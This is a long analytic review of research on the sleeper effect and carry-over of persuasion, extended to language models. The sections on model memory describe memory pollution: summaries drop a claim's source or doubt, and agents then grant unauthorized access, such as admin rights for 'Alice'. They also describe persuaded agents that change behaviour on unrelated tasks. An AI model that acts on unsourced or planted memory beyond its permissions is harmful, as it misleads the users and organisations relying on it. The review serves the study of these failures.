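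Gillig and Greenwald also make a logical objection. People may stop connecting a message with its source, and a reminder may restore the connection, without any rise in persuasion in the meantime. The source's influence could disappear just because the effect of the credible version fades.

They had planned to use the sleeper effect to study something else, but couldn't produce it. In seven experiments with 656 people, they showed videotaped talks against penicillin, against annual medical checkups, or in favor of massive doses of vitamin C. To make a talk seem untrustworthy, they attributed it to a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine or, in later experiments, warned that the content was not necessarily factual. They measured opinions soon after the talk and again 10 to 14 days later.

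Agreement with the untrustworthy source stayed flat, and the combined sample was large enough to detect a half-point rise on a 15-point scale 95 percent of the time. Agreement with the credible source fell significantly among people who received no counterarguments from the researchers. Gillig and Greenwald had therefore reproduced the relative pattern and could explain it by the ordinary fading of the credible source's influence.

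Gillig and Greenwald also found that no laboratory study had reported a statistically significant rise. Later researchers had instead counted the relative pattern as a sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald noted that about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their own shelves treated the effect as established, but concluded that if it exists, they did not know where to find it.

### When the cue comes last

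Gillig and Greenwald had described the source before the talk. Gruder and colleagues (1978) put a blunt cue after the message. The cue was a note that the conclusion was false, a statement meant to provoke resistance, or both. In the three conditions where the cue almost eliminated the message's immediate effect, agreement later rose by 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations. In three others, the message kept an immediate effect of 0.33 to 0.40, and agreement later rose by only 0.00 to 0.17.

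Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) then varied the order of the cue and the message in 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the cue came second. In the last experiment, people read an argument against a four-day work week. When the cue came afterward, agreement rose by 0.23 for a short version of the argument and 0.30 for a long one. When the cue came first, agreement fell by 0.08.

Across all 72 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín found no absolute sleeper effect. Agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations both among people who had received a discounting cue and among people who had received no message. The effect appeared only under certain conditions. The table shows the average change in agreement among people who received a discounting cue.

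| Condition | Cue before message | Cue after message |
|---|---|---|
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Message given once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Topic affects the audience | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Topic does not affect the audience | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Audience knows the topic well | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Audience knows it less well | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The rise averaged 0.25 when the cue came last and people were able and motivated to think about the message, significantly more than the 0.08 in the no-message groups. This is a small effect, and the typical study had only 27 people in its discounting-cue group. By a rough calculation, a study of that size would detect a rise of 0.25 only about one time in five, which helps explain why the experiments disagreed for so long.

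These conditions are less certain. All ten data sets that combined a relevant topic with a late cue came from three research reports, and nine used disclaimers, resistance-provoking statements or both. The benefit of thinking about the message is therefore hard to separate from the effect of those cues. Disclaimers produced an average rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Even when people learned about the untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The familiar explanation that people forget the speaker was untrustworthy therefore has weaker support than the explanation that they forget a retraction.

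Kumkale and Albarracín also found that the later rise was larger when the message had a smaller immediate effect (slope −0.48). They concluded that the cue must first suppress the message, but said that the relation might be a statistical necessity. The immediate effect is C₁ − N₁ and the later rise is C₂ − C₁, so both depend on the cue group's immediate score, C₁. If C₁ is too low by chance, the immediate effect looks smaller and the rise looks larger.

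With groups of equal size, chance alone gives a slope of −(1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between people's scores at the two times. Kumkale and Albarracín's average r was .42, which gives a slope of −0.29. Their estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16, is compatible with that value. The same problem affects the comparison between conditions in Gruder and colleagues' experiments.

Later research has extended the idea but not settled it. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) put warnings on false news headlines and found that belief in the headlines rose over two weeks, even when the warning came before the headline. The rise was smaller than when the warning appeared with the headline, but based on the 2004 results we would expect no rise. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, describe a sleeper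 effect in which the source gains influence. People at first discount an expert because the arguments are weak, but later they forget the arguments and remember the expert's endorsement.

### Two explanations

The first explanation is dissociation, the idea that Hovland and Weiss adopted. People still have the source in memory, but it no longer comes to mind when they think about the message. The second is differential decay, which Pratkanis and colleagues proposed. It treats the message and the cue as two opposing communications whose effects fade at different rates. With invented numbers, suppose that each has an initial effect of 0.6 standard deviations and that the message's effect halves every 30 days while the cue's halves every 10. After t days, the net effect is

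0.6 × 2^(−t/30) − 0.6 × 2^(−t/10).

The net effect is zero at first, 0.18 after 10 days, 0.23 after 24 days and 0.14 after 60. Differential decay therefore predicts a temporary rise, which an experimenter who waits too long could miss.

The explanations also differ on whether the order of cue and message matters. Pratkanis and colleagues argued that information people receive first lasts longer, so the cue fades faster than the message only if the cue comes last. Dissociation alone does not explain why order would matter. The order results therefore favor differential decay, though Petty and Cacioppo suggested instead that people who see the cue first may ignore the arguments, or find them convincing and ignore the cue, so that the two never cancel out.

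Dissociation predicts that people can name the source when asked and still fail to take it into account. In 11 data sets that measured memory for the cue, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people could recall or recognize it. In Gruder and colleagues' second experiment and Pratkanis and colleagues' last one, between 0.5 and 8.4 percent could. This suggests that people often forget the cue itself, but people who fail to recall a cue may still recognize it, so failed recall doesn't prove that it has left memory. Reminders don't separate the explanations either, because a reminder restores the connection between message and cue under dissociation and presents the cue again under differential decay.

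The length of the delay made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis. This fits poorly with a simple version of either explanation, although averaging over different delays could hide an effect that rises and then falls.

### What could replace time in a language model

The passage of time does nothing to a language model by itself. If a user reopens a conversation after a month, the model computes its answer from the same text it would have had a minute later. To create a delay, an experimenter has to change that text, which is possible in at least three ways:

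- **Intervening text.** The model can work on something else before the second measurement, as in the eight-question delay that Jeong and colleagues used. The message and the cue both stay in the context window, but the model may rely on them less, or rely on one more than the other. There is a precedent in the human research, since about a fifth of the data sets in the meta-analysis took their measurements within a single session.
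- **A full context window.** When a conversation outgrows the window, some systems remove the oldest text first. If the cue came after the message, the message disappears first and its influence should simply fade. If the cue came before the message, the cue disappears first and the message's influence could suddenly rise. This is the reverse of the human order effect.
- **A summary or stored memory.** A model often writes the notes that some products carry from one conversation to the next. If a note keeps the claim and drops its source, the model has the message without the cue.

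The last case is the closest to a sleeper effect, though the loss is more complete than when a person dissociates a message from its source. If the system keeps only the note, a later question cannot bring the source back.

### Lost sources in model memory

Experiments show that such notes often lose information about sources. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations from customer-service tasks. In one version of each pair, the user states a claim, while in the other the same claim comes only from another source, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products.

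Of the claims that did not come from the user, the models kept 26.0 percent on average and recorded 17.8 percent in a form that overstated the source's standing. About two thirds of the surviving claims had therefore lost the information that should have limited their use. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the remaining one the model kept none of these claims. The models kept 61.5 percent of users' own claims, so they did treat the other sources as less important, but mostly by leaving claims out rather than by recording where they came from.

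When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the relevant claim, the models recorded 55.8 percent of claims with too much standing. The figure fell to 9.9 percent when the researchers also told them to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it.

Losing the source also affected later actions. In 50.3 percent of cases on average, models given a memory without its source took an action that the original source did not permit. This is evidence about whether a model treats a note as permission to act, which is different from whether it has come to agree with a message.

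Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, examined which part of the lost information matters. In every trial, two commercial memory products took a casual remark that an employee, Alice, had been promoted to administrator and rewrote it as a fact, while a store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave five models the false claim in several wordings and counted how often they granted Alice access she should not have had.

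The flat claim led to unauthorized access in 81 percent of cases for every model. Attributing the claim to "a user" reduced the rate substantially in only one model, to 47 percent, and a forged official source left it at 81 percent. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator reduced it to between 0 and 40 percent. The identical 81 percent figures come from the mix of requests that Kwon built into the test, so they are not five separate measurements, and the contrast between wordings is more informative.

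Removing a cue can strengthen a message's effect only if the cue was suppressing it. In Kwon's experiment, expressions of doubt weakened the claim's effect and attributing the claim to a user mostly did not, so losing the doubt should matter more than losing the attribution. The human results are loosely similar, with disclaimers producing larger sleeper effects than untrustworthy sources.

Kwon also buried an early remark about Alice's administrator role under unrelated conversation. The agent granted none of the 16 requests when the conversation later mentioned that she had lost the role, but 69 or 75 percent, depending on the memory product, when she had lost it outside the conversation. So an outdated claim can keep its influence, but this design doesn't show whether a claim the model had at first rejected gained influence later.

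A model may also retain information about a source but make little use of it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), models that were similarly good at recognizing the more reliable source differed widely in how much the source's record affected their choices. An experiment therefore can't determine whether a source still influences a model by testing whether the model can name it.

Sources can also disappear for more mundane reasons. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an early version of a memory system rebuilt its notes from a fixed list of fields and silently deleted any others, including the count of each note's support. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), anyone checking a note without such information can examine only its content. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) addresses this by requiring every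 stored claim to point to the passage that supports it.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) names the sleeper effect as a human parallel to polluted memory in AI agents. But there seems to be no published experiment that measures a model's stance soon after a message and again after a substitute delay, with message-only, cue and no-message groups. Whether language models show a sleeper effect is therefore untested. A direct test could work as follows:

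1. Find a message that moves the model's stance by itself, and a cue that almost cancels it.
2. Run four groups: message only, message then cue, cue then message, and no message.
3. Ask for the model's stance in a copy of the conversation and discard the copy, so that the question and answer don't affect what follows.
4. Continue each original conversation through unrelated questions, removal of the oldest text, an ordinary summary, or a summary that must keep sources and expressions of doubt.
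5. Ask for the stance again and, in a separate copy, ask where the claim came from. In another copy, remind the model of the cue before asking for its stance.

If lost source information produces a sleeper effect, the cue groups should move toward the message's position after an ordinary summary, and by more than the no-message group. They should move little after a summary that keeps the source and the doubt, and the reminder should undo most of the shift that follows an ordinary summary.

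Zhan and colleagues' rates give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose the cue at first cancels the message completely, and any claim that survives without its source then has its full effect. If the summary keeps the claim but drops its source 17.8 percent of the time, the cue group's average would rise from zero to about 18 percent of the message's full effect. That average would combine many conversations with no effect and a few with the full effect, so the experimenter should read the summaries as well as compare the groups.

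## Transfer to behavior on unrelated matters

The follow-up studies of decay and the sleeper effect were all about the topic of the original message. For unrelated behavior, the first question is why an opinion about privacy law would affect a search for diabetes treatments at all.

### Three routes

The woman's new opinion might affect her search through a broader value, such as self-reliance. An effect of this kind should appear only in acts that she sees as serving that value.

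After changing her mind in half an hour, she might also come to see herself as someone who listens to good arguments, or as someone who is easily persuaded. Her later behavior would then change in ways that fit this new self-image.

Or the conversation might change her mood (the "disposition route"), which should affect almost anything she does next, though probably not for long.

| Route | Her colleague argues for self-reliance | Her colleague argues for regulation |
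|---|---|---|
| Value | More interest in diet and exercise | More interest in public health programs |
| Self-image | Depends on what she concludes about herself | The same, if she gave way in both cases |
| Disposition | For example, a hastier search | The same hastier search |

Reversing the argument is therefore a useful but imperfect test. A self-image can follow the position itself ("I'm a person who looks after herself"), and that would be hard to tell apart from a value.

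The value route should also produce very small effects, at least in people. Suppose the conversation moves her opinion by 0.5 standard deviations, and the value moves by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of opinion. Suppose the value also correlates with her way of searching at .13, the average Kraus found between general attitudes and particular acts. Her search would then change by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.13), and an experiment would need roughly 41,000 people per group to detect that.

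### Neighboring attitudes

The nearest kind of transfer is to attitudes on related subjects. Glaser, Dickel and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral attitude change*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In generalization, people change their attitude toward the subject of the message, and the change spreads to related subjects. In displacement, only the related attitudes change. For example, the woman might concede nothing to her colleague about privacy but still become a little more skeptical of other regulation.

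Displacement would matter a great deal for carry-over, because an experimenter who checked only the stated stance would classify the person as unpersuaded and might not look for effects elsewhere. But the evidence for it is thin. Linne, Glaser and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with 471 people to test whether rejecting the first change leads to displacement and accepting it leads to generalization. The paper's subtitle calls the displacement effect "elusive". Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024) then tried to provoke displacement with a blatant attempt at influence and found generalization instead. The displacement pattern appeared only among the 65 participants who had resisted the attempt. They were not randomly assigned to resist, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the message.

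Generalization is not guaranteed either. Another paper titled *Lateral Attitude Change* reports an experiment with 180 students that used arguments against an unconditional basic income, which came from either a majority or a minority. The experiment found no good evidence of lateral change of either kind. All these experiments measured attitudes, so they can help show whether an opinion spreads, but not whether anyone then acts differently.

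### Changing a value directly

The psychologist Milton Rokeach thought that a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values determine many or all of the person's attitudes and behavior. A change in one value should therefore affect many attitudes and behaviors. He thought ordinary persuasion was a poor way to change values, so he instead made people aware of an inconsistency they already had, so that they became dissatisfied with themselves.

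In the standard procedure, called self-confrontation, students ranked 18 values by importance, including freedom and equality. They then saw how other students had ranked them, and the experimenter explained what a low ranking for equality implied. A student who thought of himself as fair-minded would find that he had ranked equality low. According to the summary in *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior* (Pleban, Dyer and colleagues, 1983), students who went through the procedure rated equality higher afterward. When the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, invited them to join months later, they were more likely to do so than a control group. Two follow-up studies in 1972 confirmed the findings, though Rokeach was an author of both.

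Few studies in this literature measure a real act months later, so the result deserves its fame. But joining a civil rights organization is not unrelated behavior in the sense used here, because the procedure discussed civil rights. A thesis by William Jennings Brown shows how much that mattered. When he replaced "freedom" with "happiness" in the message but kept the reference to civil rights, students still valued equality more over the following six weeks. When he also replaced "civil rights", they did not differ from the control group on any measure. Brown concluded that the argument worked by making students feel selfish about civil rights. If he is right, the effect depended on that accusation, and the procedure is not a general way to change values.

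The experimenter's explanation also seems to be necessary. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, randomly assigned 300 students to a control group or one of four versions of the procedure, and measured their values again four weeks later. The versions that left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation produced no significant change in equality or freedom. Leaving out feedback on the student's own ranking, which he already knew, did not eliminate the change. McLellan took the lack of change in the incomplete versions as a sign that suggestion alone can't easily create the appearance of a value change. This gives some reassurance that students weren't just giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

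Pleban and colleagues tried the method on 178 new infantry officers who had given a low rating to one of three values that successful colonels rated highly: a sense of accomplishment, national security and physical fitness. About half, chosen at random, received a letter pointing out the discrepancy. By the end of the 14-week course, ratings had risen by about one point on a 7-point scale whether or not officers had received the letter. The letter accounted for at most 2 percent of the variation in change. Pleban and colleagues attribute the rise to regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time.

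Among the 40 officers who had rated accomplishment low, those who got the letter did receive better ratings for field leadership and ran two miles faster. But the researchers compared the groups on five performance measures for each of three values, and if those 15 tests were independent, chance would produce at least two significant differences about one time in six. Even if the improvement was real, a change in the value didn't cause it, since the letter had no effect on how those officers rated accomplishment. A more ordinary explanation is that the letter described what colonels admire, which told ambitious lieutenants what to work on. The letter also seems to have lacked the interpretation that McLellan found necessary, so this is a weak test of Rokeach's full procedure.

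Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method outside the classroom in a study published in 1984. They made a half-hour television program about Americans' values, broadcast it in one part of Washington State and kept it off the air in a comparable city. Some weeks later, people in both places received requests for money from organizations concerned with causes such as racial equality and the environment. People who had watched the program without interruption gave more. But viewers chose whether to watch and keep watching, so those who did may already have been more generous. With only two cities, a local difference could also be mistaken for an effect of the program.

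Even if all of Rokeach's results are sound, they support only half of the value route, the step from a changed value to attitudes and acts. The woman's colleague changed an attitude. In Rokeach's theory attitudes depend on values, and nothing in the theory implies that changing an attitude will change the value. McLellan, following Rokeach, expected that an attitude that changes while its value stays the same will drift back into line with the value. Hollen also assumed that values influence attitudes when he tested, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, whether a changed value alters attitudes toward things that people see as serving it.

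### From one act to another, and from one belief to others

Environmental psychologists who study "spillover" ask whether people who start doing one environmentally friendly thing then do more of others. The self-image route predicts that they will, because someone who recycles may come to think of herself as green. But she may also feel she has done her share and do less.

In 2019 Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that prompting one such behavior raised people's intentions to do others by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. The average effect on what people did was close to zero. A 2021 Bayesian meta-analysis by Geiger and colleagues also found weaker evidence for spillover into behavior than into intentions. This fits the gap that Webb and Sheeran found between intentions and behavior. The behaviors in these studies also share a theme, and if spillover is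 hard to find between recycling and saving electricity, it's unlikely to be strong between privacy and diabetes.

The clearest case of persuasion spreading beyond its topic comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. In them, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a language model then argued against it in three rounds, using evidence specific to what they had said. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent compared with a control conversation, and the drop was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, but by much less.

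The smaller drop may be generalization in Glaser and colleagues' sense, since many conspiracy theories rest on the same distrust of officials. Participants may also have learned something about how such theories go wrong, or felt awkward endorsing another theory just after giving one up. The outcome was again what people said they believed, and conspiracy theories are closely related to one another. None of these human studies measured behavior on a topic unrelated to the persuasion.

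### A persuaded agent and an unrelated task

Jeong and colleagues did measure such an act, in AI agents. Their main agent ran on gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each run went as follows:

1. The agent chose between opposing claims on one of five topics: social media companies' liability for users' posts, university tenure, responsibility for online privacy, climate geoengineering, and limits on acceptable risk in missions to Mars.
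2. It then received nothing, a neutral prompt (the example in their diagram is a request for a cookie recipe), or a persuasive sentence for the claim it had rejected. Another model wrote the sentence, in at most 28 words, using one of five tactics such as logic, authority or urgency.
3. After the neutral or persuasive prompt, the agent said whether it agreed, restated the position, and named a consideration it would apply if the topic came up again.
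4. The researchers asked for its stance again, announced a completely different topic, and set the task.

The agent worked on five hard programming problems, revising its code until the code passed a set of tests, and researched five topics on the web, such as how to help a friend quit smoking. For each topic, it had to open pages on at least five websites before writing a summary. The researchers ran the web tasks 150 times with no prior conversation, 150 times after a neutral one and 750 times after a persuasive one. The table shows the averages.

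| Measure | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time in seconds | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research: different pages | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Web research: different websites | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time in seconds | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

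Agents that had been through a persuasive conversation spent 34 seconds longer on web research than those that had been through a neutral one (95 percent confidence interval 25 to 43), which is the 56 percent increase reported in the abstract. On the programming problems they were 26 seconds faster and made larger revisions. Jeong and colleagues conclude that persuasion on one topic measurably affects behavior on an unrelated task.

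The column for no conversation makes this harder to accept. On most measures the persuasive runs resemble the runs with no conversation, and the neutral runs differ from both. A neutral conversation cut web research time by 22 seconds and more than doubled coding time. Compared with no conversation, persuasion added only 13 seconds of research (p = .013), 0.6 searches (p = .035) and 0.6 pages (p = .018), and did not detectably change the number of websites. With seven web measures, none of these three increases would pass the usual correction for multiple tests.

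Jeong and colleagues defend the neutral conversation as the right comparison because it has the same number of turns as the persuasive one. In principle they are correct, since extra text alters what a model does, and a comparison with no conversation can't separate that effect from the effect of persuasion. But one kind of neutral conversation can't represent neutral conversations in general. Asking for a recipe in six bullet points might make an agent brief, and then asking it to commit to a position might confuse it. If so, the 34 seconds are partly an effect of the recipe request. Testing several different neutral conversations would show how much the results vary between them, and therefore how large a difference has to be before persuasion is a plausible cause.

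### Was it the attitude?

There is little sign that a change of attitude caused the extra time in the persuasive web runs. The agent was persuaded in about two thirds of them. Those runs took 95 seconds on average, compared with 98 for the runs in which it kept its original stance. A rough interval for this difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, extends from about 14 seconds faster to 8 seconds slower for the persuaded runs. If the new stance had caused the extra time, the unpersuaded runs should have been closer to the neutral ones.

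Smaller comparisons gave mixed results. In a check that used only the evidence-based tactic, persuaded agents searched more than unpersuaded ones (5.3 searches versus 3.3, and 3.3 versus 1.8 when a different model wrote the messages). In a test with moral dilemmas about cutting in line at a deli, unpersuaded agents searched more (7.2 versus 5.3). The researchers didn't assign agents to be persuaded or not, so they are right to treat the second comparison as descriptive, and the first should be treated the same way.

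A more basic difficulty is that time, searches and page counts don't show which position an agent favors. No one would predict that an agent which now favors tenure reform and an agent which now opposes geoengineering should both spend longer reading about how to quit smoking. The value route predicts changes in which pages the agent chooses and what it recommends, and these changes should differ from claim to claim. Averaging over five topics, and over whichever side the agent rejected, would cancel most of them out. The design can therefore detect a general disposition much more easily than a transfer of attitude, and if its results reflect persuasion at all, they look like a general disposition.

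Jeong and colleagues also asked whether more persuadable agents changed their behavior more. They measured persuadability in a separate test on 56 pairs of claims, counting a change of stance only if it lasted through eight unrelated questions. Across combinations of a tactic and a persona (a short description of the agent's style, such as "polite, structured, and efficient"), persuadability did not reliably predict the change in behavior on any measure, with p-values from .083 to .854.

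This null result is weaker than it sounds, because the combinations hardly differed in persuadability. For gpt-4.1-nano, the rate of lasting changes ranged from 61 to 75 percent. The percentages imply 28 conversations for each combination, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the actual one is about 4. Using the same claims for every combination would reduce the expected variation somewhat. Even so, the combinations may not have differed in persuadability at all, in which case the behavior could not have varied with it. Jeong and colleagues warn against concluding that the two are unrelated in general.

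Another problem with the stance test is that stances also flipped, and stayed flipped, when the researchers used no persuasion tactic. This happened in 52 percent of conversations with gpt-4.1-nano, 87 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and 33 percent with Mistral Nemo. Tactics raised the figure to between 63 and 69 percent for gpt-4.1-nano and between 42 and 46 percent for Mistral Nemo, but lowered it to between 66 and 81 percent for Llama.

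Random answering can't explain flips on this scale. If a model independently picks claim A with probability p each time, the chance that it changes its answer at the second question and keeps the new answer at the third is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 percent. So something in the procedure pushed the models toward the other claim even without an argument, perhaps the order of the questions. For gpt-4.1-nano, roughly three quarters of what Jeong and colleagues call susceptibility to persuasion occurred without a tactic.

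In a last experiment they skipped the conversation and put the stance directly before the task. In 250 runs they told the agent that it believed a claim and should act consistently with the belief, which "should influence how you frame issues". In another 250 they told it the same about disbelief, and in a third 250 they told it to stay neutral. Agents told to believe made 3.2 searches and opened 4.4 pages on average, against 4.4 and 5.2 for agents told to disbelieve, who behaved much like the neutral ones. The difference in time was not significant.

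This does not show that a belief affects unrelated work, because the text instructs the agent to let the belief do so. Since the instructions mention the subject, the task is not unrelated by the definition used here. The agent also searched less when instructed to hold a belief but more after a persuasive conversation, which is hard to explain if both experiments show the same thing.

One result does suggest that persuaded agents produce worse work for users. Another model, gpt-5-mini, graded the research reports from 1 to 5, and reports from persuaded agents scored 0.20 lower overall than reports from agents with no conversation. The drop was 0.10 for unpersuaded agents, and neutral conversations raised scores by 0.13. Jeong and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, and the grader was given only the task and the report, so it couldn't check whether the sources supported the report.

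### Trained beliefs and unrelated tasks

A better test would use tasks where the belief favors a particular response, compare opposite beliefs, and include other beliefs that are equally cheerful or gloomy. Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) did all three in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, but they instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning rather than by argument.

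The six beliefs were about the self and came from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of how core beliefs shape people's reactions. They formed three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions almost never named the belief. In ten models, training raised the matching belief's share of answers from 17 percent to between 31 and 41 percent on kinds of question that the training had not included, such as how the speaker copes or why something happened.

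They then gave five sets of trained models tasks unrelated to those events. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the negative and positive belief in each pair, calculated from their results for the five sets.

| Behavior | Worthless vs. worthy | Unlovable vs. lovable | Incapable vs. capable | Pair they expected to differ most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | −12.1 | −4.3 | −4.9 | Worth |
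| Answering "I don't know" | +3.3 | +2.7 | +10.1 | Competence |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer is wrong | +9.6 | +6.1 | +12.0 | Competence |
| Expecting bad treatment from others | +10.9 | +12.8 | +8.8 | Connection |
| Giving up on hard problems | +12.9 | +3.8 | +12.6 | Competence |
| Accepting an unfavorable division | −10.0 | −7.3 | −22.3 | Worth |
| Accuracy on social reasoning | −11.3 | −12.0 | −8.2 | None |
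| Accuracy on factual questions | −2.6 | +0.1 | −1.6 | None (control) |

If the models had learned only a gloomy or cheerful tone, the three columns would be about equal. They nearly are for social reasoning and for expecting bad treatment. The models' stated confidence and their generosity in a trust game also mostly depended on whether a model's belief was negative, rather than on which negative belief it had, so all four are effects of a general disposition.

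Two behaviors depended on the specific belief. Models trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need, and models trained to believe they were incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know". In each case the expected pair differed by roughly 7 points more than the other two pairs, and it differed most in all five sets of models. The expected pair also differed most in stopping after a correction, but only narrowly in two of the three models. Contrary to the prediction, models with negative beliefs refused unfair divisions more often, and the incapable ones refused most often.

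The "I don't know" result is the most informative because Wu and colleagues could rule out a difference in knowledge. Without that option, incapable and capable models answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both had answered correctly, the incapable models gave "I don't know" an average probability of 10 to 20 percent, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the capable ones. The models weren't just repeating the phrase from training, since it appeared in only 4 of the 343 training replies for the incapable belief and in 5 of those for the worthless belief, which had a much smaller effect.

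This is reasonable evidence for the self-image route. The belief "I'm incapable" bears on any question that takes ability to answer, while an opinion about Mars missions bears on little else. The effect does not seem to require fine-tuning, since putting the belief in the prompt reproduced the behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. An earlier conversation could therefore probably do the same if it changed how a model described its own abilities, but a short argument about university tenure is unlikely to do that.

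The study is weaker as a test of Beck's theory. Wu and colleagues named an expected pair for more than a dozen measures, and only two predictions held clearly. Random guessing among three pairs would pick the largest effect about a third of the time. Repeating the test in five sets of models doesn't help much, because the sets shared the same training text, so a prediction that was right by luck in one set would tend to be right in the others. The finding that the effects are specific to a belief doesn't depend on the theory, and the size of the gaps between the columns is better evidence for that finding.

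The study's measure of behavior is also limited. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to prewritten responses, such as replies that state a need and replies that give way, whereas Jeong and colleagues' agents carried out tasks. And because every effect is a difference between models trained on opposite beliefs, we can't tell from the figures whether training a model to believe it is incapable made it more hesitant, training it to believe it is capable made it less so, or both.

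## Committing to a position by stating it

Before Jeong and colleagues gave their agents an unrelated task, they had each agent restate the position it had just heard and name a consideration it would apply in future. That step may have its own effect. Suppose the woman's colleague fails to persuade her about privacy, then asks her to argue the hands-off case in a staff debate because nobody else will. She spends ten minutes finding reasons, gives the speech, and later the view seems less wrong to her. Psychologists call this induced compliance, in which getting a person to argue for or act on a view she rejects moves her own opinion toward it.

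### A boring hour and a small payment

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known case in 1959, in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Students at Stanford University spent an hour on two tedious tasks, loading and emptying a tray of spools and turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant hadn't turned up, and asked them to tell the next participant, who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. He offered them either $1 or $20 (roughly $11 or $220 today). A control group did not do this. An interviewer later asked everyone for ratings from −5 to +5, and the table shows the averages for 20 students per group.

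| Question | No lie | Lied for $1 | Lied for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | 1.20 | −0.25 |

The $20 group's opinions hardly differed from those of the students who had not lied, though they should have changed most if people changed their opinions for money. Festinger explained the result with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict and try to reduce it. A student who knows that the tasks were dull and that he called them fun has such a conflict. Being paid $20 explains the lie, but being paid $1 doesn't. The student who got $1 can't take the lie back, but he can reduce the conflict by deciding that the tasks weren't so dull.

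Daryl Bem offered a simpler account in 1967, which he called self-perception. He argued that people often don't know quite what they think, so they infer it from what they have done, as an onlooker would, without needing to feel any discomfort. An onlooker may conclude that a man who praises a task for $1 means it, but learns little about his opinion if he was paid $20. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, an article on how avatars affect their users, reports that psychologists later accepted both theories for different cases. Self-perception seemed to fit vague attitudes better, and dissonance seemed to fit clear contradictions between belief and action.

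The two theories agree that the person must see the act as her own doing. An order accounts for a speech as well as a $20 payment does, so someone who argues under orders has no conflict to resolve and learns nothing about herself. Researchers therefore switched from varying payment to varying choice. They reminded one group that taking part was up to them and told the other group to begin. They took a larger change of opinion in the first group as the sign of dissonance.

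### From a small request to a large one

These experiments measure opinions. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) instead tested whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. Getting the small agreement first is called the "foot-in-the-door" technique.

In their first experiment, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing everything they owned. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of the 36 who had received no earlier call.

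The second experiment comes closer to testing carryover to unrelated behavior. Researchers first asked residents to display a small sign or sign a petition, either for safe driving or for keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

| First request | Residents | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
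| Small sign, safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Petition, safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Small sign, beautiful California | 21 | 48% |
| Petition, beautiful California | 19 | 47% |
| None | 24 | 17% |

The petition to keep California beautiful differed from the later request in subject, action and requester, and an ugly sign doesn't improve the scenery. So an attitude toward safe driving can't explain why these people agreed more often. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes once come to see themselves as the sort who help good causes, which is the self-image route from a persuasive message to unrelated behavior.

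The two groups had only 19 and 24 people, however, and a rough 95 percent interval for the 31-point difference runs from about 4 to 58. The second request was also civic, like the first, even if the topic differed. The researchers recorded whether people agreed to have a sign on their lawn, not whether one went up, so the outcome falls somewhere between an intention and an act.

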